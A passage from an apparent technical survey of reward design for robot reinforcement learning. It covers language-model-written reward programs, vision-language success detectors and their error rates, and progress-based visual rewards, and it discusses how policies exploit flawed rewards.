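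Chang and colleagues compared R2E with other methods on 14 tasks, using 80 candidates per search and the same language model for each method. On the six tasks from Isaac Gym, the average normalised score was 2.49 for R2E and 1.46 for Eureka. Most of this gap comes from the cabinet-opening task. The human reward scored only 0.12 out of 1 on this task, so R2E's perfect result became a normalised score of about 8. Without this task, the averages are 1.36 for R2E and 1.13 for Eureka.

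In the same experiments, Eureka scored 4.93 at turning an object in the hand, well below the human-written reward's 6.94. Ma and colleagues had found Eureka at least as good as the human-written rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks, but they used GPT-4 and five restarts. The difference in either the model or the number of restarts could explain the weaker result.

R2E's results also show how much the advantage over human rewards depends on the size of the search. When the task was to make a four-legged robot run, the human reward scored 6.33:

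| Candidates per round | Rounds | Total | Running robot | Opening a pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 4.83 | 39% |
| 16 | 3 | 48 | 5.76 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 6.57 | 75% |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 7.26 | 90% |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 7.98 | 95% |

Forty candidates over five rounds did better than 48 over three, which again suggests that revision is worth more than additional samples.

Another way to save computation is to reject bad candidates before training a full policy. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, did this for a simulated robot that has to reach a goal through a crowd. Their search has three stages:

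1. The first stage needs no training. It uses 100 recorded scenarios with 10 robot trajectories each. Simple rules rank the trajectories by success, progress and collisions, and each candidate reward ranks them by total reward. The more closely the two rankings agree, the better the candidate scores.
2. In the second stage, each of eight candidates trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward based on the results. This happens 16 times.
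3. In the third stage, the candidates train full policies for 10 million steps each, over three rounds.

The 128 small training runs together take about a million steps, a tenth of a full run. The search needs only 24 full runs and cost $4.81 in computing, compared with $18.02 for CARD, an earlier method that filters candidates before training but trains a full policy on each one that passes.

The policy trained on EvoNav's reward reached the goal in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 91.4% for CARD, 89.4% for a hand-made reward and 86.7% for Eureka. An appendix gives 84.3% for the hand-made reward, so the size of the improvement over it is uncertain. The first two stages alone reached 92.9%, so the full training runs added little to the success rate, although they reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% of attempts. The tests that need little compute evidently worked well here, but the ranking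 test covers only behaviour in the recordings. A reward could rank all of those trajectories correctly and still have a loophole that a trained policy would find.

### Replacing the search

Some researchers avoid the search by giving the language model an easier job. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to divide a task into subtasks and write a function Φ that measures overall progress. The reward is a bonus for success plus the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, with Φ as the potential. An inaccurate Φ may therefore slow learning but doesn't change which policies are optimal. This safeguard is valuable because language models make mistakes. The policy also receives a description of the current subtask, such as "grasp object".

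This method succeeded almost every time on two difficult manipulation tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole. The methods it was compared with, including Text2Reward and the simulators' expert-written rewards, succeeded less than 15% of the time. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues used Φ itself as the reward, the total reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose and then fell. This is probably the same problem as with the drawer at 195 mm.

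*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) goes further and eliminates training altogether. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code writes the robot's controller as a Python program. After each attempt, the agent receives the reward, a log of what happened and several camera images, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the controller. Each revision requires one attempt instead of a full training run. The images and logs contain far more information than a score, so this method goes beyond outcome-based supervision as defined here.

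Kumar tested the method on three simulated tasks. The agent reached a 100% success rate at lifting a cube after three calls to the language model, and at putting a can into a bin after two. It reached 91% at stacking one cube on another, after 20 versions of the controller. The first seven versions never succeeded, because the program that located the cubes was off by 5 to 8 cm and the task allowed an error of only about 2 cm. The agent traced the error to mistakes in how the program converted camera images into positions, including a wrong sign. A system that could revise only the reward couldn't have fixed these mistakes.

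In the remaining failures, the gripper bumped into the lower cube. The agent identified the cause but never found a solution. The choice of agent also mattered a great deal, since OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, failed all three tasks when given the same number of attempts. Perception was simple in these tasks because the objects were brightly coloured and the controller could find them by colour. It is unclear how well the approach would work for movements such as pen spinning, which are hard to write as a program.

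### What people still have to specify

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka as designing rewards without human intervention. For this to remove people from reward design completely, four things would have to be true:

- Some of the generated programs run.
- The system can measure the fitness of a trained policy.
- The fitness function captures what people want.
- The program has access to the variables that the reward needs.

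The experiments with 16 samples show that generating programs that run is no longer a serious problem. Measuring fitness is easy in a simulator, where a line of code can check the position of a cabinet door. On a real robot, every candidate policy needs several test attempts, and a person or a sensor has to decide which succeeded.

Most of the human judgement lies in the fitness function, because it determines which reward is kept. This function can leave out an essential part of the task. In the kettle task, the instruction is to pour water into a bucket, but the fitness function checks only whether the spout is close to the bucket. A policy that holds the kettle there without pouring would count as successful. The 91% success rate on this task therefore measures only how often the kettle is positioned correctly, which Eureka cannot distinguish from pouring.

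The task description and the fitness function can even contradict each other. For DoorOpenInward, the benchmark describes the task as closing an open door, but the fitness function gives 1 when the door handles are far apart, which means the door is open. A reward program that correctly follows the description would therefore score lower than one that rewards opening the door.

A fitness function may also be accurate but incomplete. The one for Eureka's running humanoid measured only speed. Ma and colleagues tested a version of Eureka on this task in which a person's comments replace the automatic reflection and GPT-4 writes only one program per round. They then showed 20 students videos of the resulting policy and of the best one from the normal search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments. It ran more slowly, but its gait looked safer and more stable. EvoNav's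 robot shows a similar trade-off. It collides less often than the robot with the hand-made reward, but it spends almost twice as much time where people are about to walk.

A language model can also write the fitness function. Cardenoso and Caarls presented a system that does this in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (November 2025). The system starts from a written description of the robot and the goal, without source code. A language model devises three ways to measure success and writes a program for each to rank the trained policies. Each program selects one candidate, and the next round builds on the reward selected by the majority.

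The system ran 10 times on each of five simulated tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. The best of the 10 rewards beat the simulator's default reward on three tasks: balancing a pole, making a four-legged robot run and opening a cabinet. But averaged over all 10 runs, both its results and Eureka's were below the default on every task. A user would need to run the system several times and pick the best result. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best runs with metrics they had written themselves, such as forward speed. Using the three generated measures for this final choice as well might give worse results.

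Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts*, instead use a vision-language model to describe what went wrong in videos of the trained policy, and GPT-4o then revises the reward. The model's descriptions replace the human comments in a system like Text2Reward. People still describe the task, and the reward program still reads exact object positions from the simulator. On four manipulation tasks, the average success rate was 93.7%, higher than with expert-written rewards.

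This dependence on simulator variables is the most serious obstacle to using generated rewards outside the laboratory. The reward for turning an object uses its exact orientation and rotation speed, and the kettle reward uses the positions of the spout, both handles and all 10 fingertips. As with hand-written formulas, someone would have to set up sensors or object trackers to measure these values in each new scene.

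Training in simulation partly solves this problem, because a robot needs the reward only while it is learning, and the finished policy can work from camera images alone. The policy must still cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. To address this, DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka, prompts the language model to include safety terms in the reward, since a policy can score well in simulation with violent movements that would damage a real robot. As Kumar notes, it also automates domain randomisation, which varies simulated properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy learns to tolerate the variation.

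Even then, someone has to build a simulation that includes the relevant objects. This is manageable for a robot walking on flat ground but much harder for one working in a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects. If the robot learns by practising in the real kitchen instead, it needs a reward that it can compute from its camera images.

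## Vision-language models as success detectors

A success detector takes images or video of an attempt, together with an instruction, and answers yes or no to whether the robot completed the task:

f(video or images, instruction) → yes or no

HIL-SERL's success classifiers each cover a single task. A detector built on a VLM takes the task instruction as input, so the same network can check whether a mug is on a shelf and then whether a plug is in a socket, without anyone collecting new images in between.

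The definition of success must also specify when to judge it. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) judges whether the instruction is complete at the end of the attempt, so dropped or misplaced objects and unfinished attempts all count as failures.

### Success as a question about a video

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as visual question answering and called the approach SuccessVQA. People watched recorded attempts and marked the moment of success. The team then cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and paired each clip with a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The correct answer is yes if the clip ends in a successful state. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, DeepMind's 3-billion-parameter VLM, on these questions.

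They did this separately for a simulated household, a real arm that inserts and removes gears, and first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs. In the first two domains, they compared Flamingo with a detector engineers had designed for that domain. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | Specialised detector | Flamingo |
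|---|---|---|
| Household, new attempts | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Household, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Household, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Inserting gears, usual camera | 98.0–99.1% | 94.4–96.0% |
| Inserting gears, different camera | 50.9–78.0% | 89.7–91.0% |
| Inserting gears, extra objects in view | 71.8–88.8% | 90.6–96.1% |

Flamingo was much more accurate than the other detector with a new camera position. Both detectors' scores under the usual camera are inflated because that test set includes all the training recordings. Flamingo was less accurate at detecting whether a gear had come out, scoring 82% to 87% under the usual camera. On new household tasks, it did better than guessing but far worse than people, who scored about 88% rather than 100% because they sometimes disagreed with each other. On the first-person videos, it scored 99% on the training clips and 62% on new ones.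 Without fine-tuning, it scored 50%, so in 2023 this VLM could not detect success in such videos by itself.

Du and colleagues also used the detectors to choose which demonstrations a policy should imitate. For the large gear, the policy trained on Flamingo's choices succeeded in 30% of 100 attempts, compared with 33% for the policy trained on the specialised detector's choices. A detector that makes a few more errors can apparently still be good enough to filter human demonstrations.

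### From an answer to a reward

The simplest reward is 1 if the VLM writes "yes" and 0 if it writes "no". This throws information away, because the VLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) before it writes one. If z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for the two answers, then

p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is higher than z_no by 0.1 in one attempt and by 3 in another. Then p(yes) is 0.52 in the first and 0.95 in the second, yet the most likely word is "yes" both times. A learner can use p(yes) as a graded reward, or give a reward of 1 only when p(yes) exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

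Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, published in February 2026, used a threshold to filter imagined attempts. A video model predicts what the cameras would see if the robot followed its policy, and produces 500 such attempts per task in each round. A VLM with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL, looks at 16 frames of each one, and the policy learns to imitate the attempts that pass. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the VLM on real attempts that people had labelled, but its direct answers were still too optimistic. On 40 trajectories with human labels, the direct answers were:

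| | Answered yes | Answered no |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes | 15 | 7 |
| 18 failures | 8 | 10 |

The VLM accepted 68% of the successes and 44% of the failures. Guo and colleagues then required p(yes) to exceed 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false positives. A stricter threshold cannot recover the seven missed successes and may reject more, but this matters little when the video model can always generate more attempts. On a real robot, every discarded success wastes practice time.

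The average success rate on five real tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds. Imitating the successful real attempts alone raised it to 75.2%. People labelled those attempts, so the detector accounts for at most the remaining 11.6 percentage points, and the video model also contributed to that gain.

### Reading the probability of "True"

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, get a reward from a VLM without any fine-tuning. Their prompt contains the video and the statement that it shows a robot completing the given task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is

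r_t = log p("True" | video up to step t, instruction)

They chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. They also tried the probability of the whole instruction given the video, which worked less well. A likely reason is that an apple anywhere in the video makes the word "apple" probable, even if the robot never peels it.

The reward depends on the instruction. Over 150 successful attempts, it averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. However, −1.68 corresponds to a typical probability of only about 0.19, so the score can rank attempts well while a threshold of 0.5 rejects many real successes.

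To detect success, Chen and colleagues combine the rise in the log-probability of "True" relative to "False" from the start to the end of the video with a score from a direct yes-or-no question about the whole video. They tested the method on 279 attempts and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC was 0.939 with an 8-billion-parameter VLM and 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.930 for Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data. AUROC measures only ranking, so a robot that learns from these scores still needs a threshold to separate successes from failures. The combined score also uses the mean and spread across all test attempts, so an engineer would have to fix those values in advance to judge a single new attempt.

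Token probabilities are sensitive to details that should not matter, such as prompt formatting. When Chen and colleagues put the same prompt in standard chat format, the correlation between the score and the order of the video frames fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for the smaller VLM. Some commercial models accept only chat-formatted input, which may be why TOPReward worked less well with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

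The score was still good enough to improve a policy. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the parts of demonstrations in which r_t rose, and the resulting policy beat plain imitation on all six real tasks. For putting a cube in a cup, the result improved from 6 to 9 out of 10.

### Which frames, and from which cameras

A detector's accuracy also depends on which images it receives. The final frame alone may not show whether the robot did the task, because a drawer that is closed in that frame may have been closed all along. Chen's detector normally receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from every other camera. With final frames only, its AUROC on robots and laboratories it had not seen in training fell from 0.890 to 0.776.

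Ten evenly spaced frames from a 20-second attempt are about 2.2 seconds apart, so they can still miss a robot spilling some water and setting the cup upright again. More cameras help when the arm blocks the view, but the VLM then has to recognize the same object in images taken from different sides.

### How often a "yes" is right

How many of a detector's rewards are correct also depends on how often the policy succeeds, as the earlier example of a detector with 10% errors showed. Let s be that success rate, t the share of successes that the detector accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The share of rewards that belong to real successes is

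s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f)

For the detector in that example, with t = 90% and f = 10%, 100 attempts give:

| Policy's success rate | True rewards | False rewards | Share of rewards that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 99% |

Every row uses the same detector. Its rewards are mostly wrong for a beginner and almost all correct for an expert because a beginner produces many more failures for the detector to misjudge.

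A stricter detector that accepts 60% of successes and 2% of failures has a balanced accuracy of only 79%, compared with 90% for the first detector. But at a success rate of 10%, it gives 6 true rewards and 1.8 false ones per 100 attempts, so 77% of its rewards are correct. Choosing by balanced accuracy would select the wrong detector for a learner that can tolerate missed successes but not false rewards.

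The share of rewards that are correct depends on how often the policy succeeds. In VLAW, Guo and colleagues started from a policy with a 46% success rate. If the vision-language model's direct answers had error rates similar to those on the 40 trajectories, about 57% of the trajectories it rewarded would be actual successes. For a policy with a 10% success rate, the share would be 15%.

### Why false positives usually do more harm

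If the errors are random, they slow learning without changing its direction. An action that succeeds with probability P earns an average reward of f + (t − f)P. In the earlier mug example, handle grasps succeed 90% of the time and rim grasps 50%. With t = 90% and f = 10%, they earn 0.82 and 0.50 on average. With the error rates of VLAW's direct answers, the averages are 0.66 and 0.56. The handle grasp earns more in both cases, but with VLAW's error rates the robot would need roughly 25 times as many attempts as with perfect labels to detect the difference as clearly.

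A VLM's errors are rarely random, because it tends to make the same mistake on similar images. Suppose a detector accepts 80% of attempts that end with a cube held above a bowl. Holding the cube there is easy, so a policy that manages it 95% of the time gets an average reward of 0.76. A policy that drops the cube into the bowl half the time gets about 0.50. The learner will settle on hovering, and better exploration won't help because hovering has the higher average reward.

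A systematic false negative is usually less serious than a systematic false positive. If the detector rejects every success in which the arm hides the bowl, the policy can still earn its reward by placing the cube and moving the arm away. But if the detector rejects every success the policy can currently produce, the policy has nothing to learn from. Lee and colleagues draw the same distinction between rewarding failures, which reinforces the wrong behaviour, and underrating successes, which weakens the signal.

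Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested whether false positives harm learning more than false negatives, using agents in games and grid worlds. They rewarded agents by how closely a VLM's numerical representation of their behaviour matched that of the instruction. These agents often did worse than agents that received only a bonus for exploring. When they added artificial errors to otherwise correct rewards, false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did. They explain this theoretically: a false positive makes a situation look closer to the goal than it is, whereas an underestimate does not worsen the limit on how far the policy can fall short. The experiments used similarity scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and no robots, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

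Success detectors can also determine when a robot moves on to its next step. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested this use in a system where a VLM gives a robot one command after another, flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the detector's answers. Flipping 10% did not lower performance. At higher rates, false positives hurt performance badly because the robot moved on from unfinished steps. False negatives hurt it moderately, since a later check usually caught the success. In practice, a detector might miss the same success at every check, which would leave the robot stuck on a finished step.

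A success detector's errors matter most early in training. When successes are rare, false rewards make up a larger share of all rewards. A policy rewarded for hovering will hover more often and try other movements less, so its later data is less likely to include the real solution. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC also keep learning from old attempts with wrong labels. Missed successes do more harm early on too. If only one attempt in a batch of a hundred succeeds, rejecting it leaves the policy with no success to learn from.

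### Asking only about promising frames

A beginner's attempts also look unlike anything that a clear picture of success would show. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, published in October 2026, therefore don't ask the VLM about most of them. Their method, VLMeg, uses an unmodified VLM, GPT-5.5, as follows:

1. A video generator, fine-tuned on three to five expert videos of the task, receives the first image of the attempt and produces a video of the task succeeding from there.
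2. While the robot acts, a small network compares each camera image with the last part of this generated video.
3. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt gets a success reward of 0 without a call to the VLM.
4. Otherwise, the method picks the most similar image from the whole attempt, called the key observation.
5. The VLM receives the first image, the final generated image and the key observation, and outputs 1 if the key observation shows the completed task.

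The robot also earns a smaller reward for following the generated video, since a bare success signal would be too rare to learn from.

Two small tests explain the design. When judging whether a robot had turned a faucet, the VLM was right 42% of the time from the image alone and 100% of the time with the reference images. This held only when the arm was near its position in the expert video. When the arm was elsewhere, the VLM recognised 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures. It said yes to one image in five whether or not the task was complete, so its answers carried no information. Each of these sets had only 10 successes and 10 failures, but the difference is very large.

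On 12 simulated tasks, policies trained with VLMeg did better than those trained with any of five VLM-based reward models. This may be partly due to the extra reward for following the video, which the other methods did not receive. Comparisons between versions of VLMeg are more informative. Asking the VLM about the last frame of every attempt took more calls and gave less accurate judgements and worse policies. Without the VLM, a policy could collect reward by copying the expert's arm movements without touching the object. Replacing GPT-5.5 with an open model of 8 billion parameters also made the policies much worse.

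The method uses an unmodified VLM, but its generality is still limited. Every task needs expert videos, a fine-tuned video generator and a similarity network, and Liu and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each task. In the door-opening prompt, for instance, they specify that a partly open door doesn't count as success.

### An open detector and its competitors

RoboJev, also from October 2026, goes to the other extreme and uses one detector for every task. Chen fine-tuned an open VLM with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 robot attempts. The detector computes a success probability from its scores for the tokens "true" and "false". Each judgement takes about 0.26 seconds on a data-centre processor, and a thousand judgements cost about $0.19 in computing, so the detector adds little to the cost of practice on a real robot.

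| Model | Frames from main camera | Familiar robot (268 attempts) | Unseen laboratories and robots (459) | Clear community videos (135) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| The VLM it started from | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
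| Robometer | Whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% | not reported |

The community column gives ordinary accuracy, and the other two give balanced accuracy. RoboJev received more images than the commercial models, so the table doesn't show which model would be best with equal inputs. All three commercial models also labeled part of RoboJev's training data.

Fine-tuning helped RoboJev with the familiar robot, but in new places it did no better than the VLM it started from. Similarly, on *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark of 2,197 manipulation attempts, all five specialised detectors that could be compared with their base models did worse than those models. A developer with a new robot should therefore test an ordinary VLM before adopting a specialised one.

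RoboJev's probabilities were also less accurate in new settings. They differed from the actual success rate by an average of 3 percentage points for the familiar robot and 15 for the unseen ones, where they were often too low. A threshold of 0.8 that works in one laboratory could therefore reject a large share of real successes in another, so Chen recommends choosing the threshold using labelled attempts from the new setting. He has built the software to use RoboJev as a reward but has not yet measured what policies learn from it.

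### Google's models for judging robots

Google DeepMind sells access to VLMs that it trains for reasoning about robots. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, call success detection "a cornerstone of autonomy" because a robot must decide whether to retry a step or start the next one. In Google's tests, the model of that name, released in April 2026, detects success better than its predecessor and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with one camera or several. In one demonstration, it combines several camera views to recognise when a blue pen is in a black pen holder.

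Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, followed in July. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it judges success from raw video instead of still images, which lets it catch spills and slips in the middle of an attempt. They also report its highest accuracy yet on success detection, along with results on two related abilities:

| Ability | What the model has to do | Result |
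|---|---|---|
| Progress classification | Assign each frame to one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete | 57.4% correct |
| Moment finding | Identify the frame in which an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring | 91.3% accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds |

Random guessing over five equally common bands would score 20%, so 57.4% is useful but far from reliable. A success detector also doesn't need to distinguish 50% complete from 70% complete, since it only has to tell whether the robot has finished. The timing error matters only in some tasks. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres per second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres, but a robot that has just put down a cup can wait another second.

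Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's documentation, lists success detection as an intended use but prohibits safety-critical applications.

### Hard cases

Sometimes the images don't show whether the robot succeeded. A wrist camera may lose sight of the target, or the video may end before the object comes to rest. When one person labelled 200 community videos for Chen, 65 were too unclear to judge. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures, so the 93.3% in the table applies only to the other 135. A detector that can only answer yes or no must still label unclear videos, and either answer may produce a wrong reward. Dropping these attempts from training would be safer, but a detector would first have to recognise them, and a probability near 0.5 is only a rough sign of poor visibility.

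VLMs have difficulty judging whether an object held over its target has been placed, even with a clear view. Lee and colleagues report that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put it. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of VLMs as the only reward for robot learning, lists this among the recurring errors of every model it tested. The models gave credit when an object was near or lined up with its goal, before the task was complete. In such cases, images of success and failure differ only by a few centimetres of space or the position of the gripper's two fingers. *FailBench* shows that the general difficulty is judging contact. Detectors were reliable when they could tell success from which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks, where success depends on parts fitting together.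 For these tasks, a force sensor or a reading of the gripper's width may help more than a better VLM.

Success detectors differ in how they treat a success that the robot later undoes. In the earlier example, the arm puts a mug on the shelf but knocks it off before the attempt ends. RoboJev's rule counts this as a failure. VLMeg would probably count it as a success, because it picks the image that looks most like the finished task, which comes from before the fall. Du and colleagues used a different rule in each domain. A household task counted as a success if any clip from the attempt showed success. For the gears, the first clip had to show failure and the last one success, so a robot got no credit for a gear that was already in place or that fell out again. The household rule would count the fallen mug as a success, but it suits an instruction like "hit the candle using the pillow", which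 leaves no lasting result.

Finally, the instruction may not fully specify what counts as success. One task in VLAW is to transfer some peanuts to a bowl. People scored an attempt as a success only if most of the peanuts that left the scoop landed in the bowl, but the instruction doesn't include this condition. A detector that reads only the instruction could accept an attempt that scatters half of them across the table, and it would be hard to call that a perception error. The problem is also common in simulation benchmarks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed attempts in which about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or a check that contradicted it. A longer instruction can fix this problem, which better vision cannot, but someone has to decide in advance on details such as how many peanuts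 may end up on the table.

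## Visual rewards that measure progress

A success detector gives the same answer to a robot that never touched the mug and to one that carried it almost to the shelf. A progress reward tells these attempts apart:

f(images so far, instruction) → a number from 0 (nothing done) to 1 (task complete)

Some models score every frame, while others give one score for the whole attempt, often from 1 to 5.

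### Progress, success probability and value

Progress describes how far the task has advanced, whatever the robot does next. A success probability also depends on the policy. Here are some invented numbers for the mug task:

| Moment | Progress | Chance of success, skilled policy | Chance of success, clumsy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm has not moved yet | 0 | 95% | 20% |
| The gripper holds the mug firmly above the shelf | 0.8 | 99% | 70% |
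| The mug is slipping out of the gripper above the shelf | 0.8 | 50% | 5% |

The success probability is a value function for the robot's own policy, while progress corresponds to the value function of an expert's policy. With a reward of −1 per step, an expert who needs T steps has a value of −(T − t) after t steps. Dividing by T and adding 1 gives t/T. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2024) defines progress this way, as a value that rises from 0 to 1 along an expert's trajectory. A clumsy robot can therefore be at 0.8 on the expert's scale and still be very likely to fail.

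Even with perfectly accurate scores, rewarding the increase in progress is safer than rewarding its current level, because a robot rewarded for the level may wait just short of the goal, as with the drawer at 195 mm.

### Why failures are hard to label

Labelling a good demonstration takes almost no work. If the recording has T frames and ends when the task is complete, frame t gets the label

p_t = t/T

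In a 70-frame video of the mug task, frame 35 is labelled 0.5. This label measures time, so it depends on the operator's pace. If one operator grasps the mug halfway through their video and another does so a fifth of the way through theirs, the same grasp is labelled 0.5 in one video and 0.2 in the other. A network trained to minimise squared error would predict a value in between.

Recordings also often continue after the task is finished. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) watched ten videos from each data source and marked when the task was complete. They then set one cutoff per source, usually at 80% to 95% of the recording. In one dataset the cutoff was 70%, so without this correction, frames showing a finished task would have had labels as low as 0.7.

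For a failed attempt, t/T is wrong. Suppose the arm lifts the mug, drops it at step 45 and spends the last 25 steps pushing it along the table. The final frame would get a 1, but the correct label could be 0, because the mug is back on the table, or 0.3, because it is now closer to the shelf. Someone would have to make such decisions frame by frame. Yet failed attempts are the ones a reward model most needs to score correctly, because a robot that is still learning mostly fails.

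### Early methods: similarity and comparison

The first visual rewards of this kind needed no progress labels. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector s and another that turns a sentence into a vector g, and it learns to make the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

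R = (s · g) / (‖s‖ ‖g‖)

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this reward to teach poses to a simulated humanoid from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned five of the eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100% success rate. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. For the poses they used to compare CLIP models of different sizes, only the largest public model worked. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, the reward worked only after they made the simulator's graphics more realistic.

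Much of an image has nothing to do with the task, so Rocamonde and colleagues added a second sentence for the neutral state, "a humanoid robot", with the vector b. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the improved reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. With α = 0, this is the cosine again, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s · g. With α = 1, only the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

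LIV, also from 2023, fine-tuned such a model on videos of people, using an objective designed for learning value functions. It scores an image by its distance from a goal image or a task description.

Similarity rewards work better for whole-body poses, which fill the image, than for manipulation, where a few centimetres can separate success from failure. *Preference VLM* (2025) plotted the similarity reward along an expert's trajectory and found that it only partly tracked the expert's progress.

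*RL-VLM-F* (2024) asks a VLM to compare images instead of scoring them. Given the goal and two images from the robot's practice, the VLM first describes how well the goal is achieved in each. A second prompt then asks it to choose the better image based on this description. The method trains a reward model on these labels and updates it as the robot collects new images. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the procedure to a fixed dataset. It discards pairs in which the VLM finds no clear difference and fits the reward with the Bradley–Terry model described earlier.

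Comparisons also work for failures, since a VLM can rank a mug beside the shelf as closer to the goal than a mug on the floor without scoring either. However, each reward model covers only one task, and a single image may not show what happened before it.

### Shuffling and rewinding

Ma, Hejna and colleagues returned to numbers with Generative Value Learning (GVL), which asks an unmodified VLM what percentage of the task is complete in each frame of a video. When the frames are in order, the VLM tends to produce steadily rising percentages even if the robot achieves nothing. GVL therefore shuffles them:

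1. It takes 30 frames from the video and puts them in random order.
2. It gives the VLM the instruction and the true first frame. Without this frame, the VLM often couldn't tell putting a mug on a shelf from taking it off, because the reversed video is just as plausible.
3. The VLM writes a percentage for each shuffled frame, with its earlier answers still in view, which helps to keep the numbers consistent.
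4. GVL puts the percentages back in chronological order.

If the mug falls, the last frame looks much like the first, and its place in the sequence no longer suggests a high number. The prompt can also include solved examples, even from other tasks or from videos of people.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced value-order correlation to test GVL on more than 300 tasks without labelling frames. It measures how closely the ranking of the predicted values matches the order of the frames. The correlation is 1 if the predicted values rise throughout an expert video and −1 if they fall throughout. A high correlation doesn't show that the model can recognise failure, because a model that only counted frames in an ordered video would also score 1.

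ReWiND, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes artificial failures from demonstrations. It plays a video forwards and then reverses part of it, so that a gripper carrying a mug towards a shelf, for example, appears to move it partway back. The progress labels rise during the forward part and fall during the reversed part. As Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues describe it, a small network learns to predict these labels from image and text vectors that other models compute.

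Rewinding a demonstration video requires no new footage and trains a network to predict drops in progress. But rewound videos look different from many real failures. In a rewound video, a mug moves backward in a firm grip and never slips, and if the original video continues past the release, the mug appears to jump back into the gripper. Lee and colleagues object that rewinding ignores what the demonstration contains.

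### RoboReward: new instructions for old videos

Robot datasets contain few failures because people record demonstrations to show a robot what to do, and usually keep the successful ones. A reward model trained only on successes could achieve a low error by giving every complete video the top score, so developers have to create negative examples.

RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, grades the end of each attempt from 1 to 5:

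| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

The training data come from two sources. Open X-Embodiment is a collection of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues use at most 1,200 from each of its datasets and score each one 5 on the five-point scale. RoboArena contains real attempts by robot policies, including many failures. People had graded these attempts from 0 to 100, and the researchers convert the grades to the same five-point scale.

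The first way to create failures is to keep the video and change the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes the scene and the robot's actions from one frame per second, then plans instructions that the same video would fulfil to different degrees. A smaller language model writes the instructions one at a time, from the lowest score to the highest. GPT-5 mini then checks the set, and if the scores are inconsistent, the process starts again.

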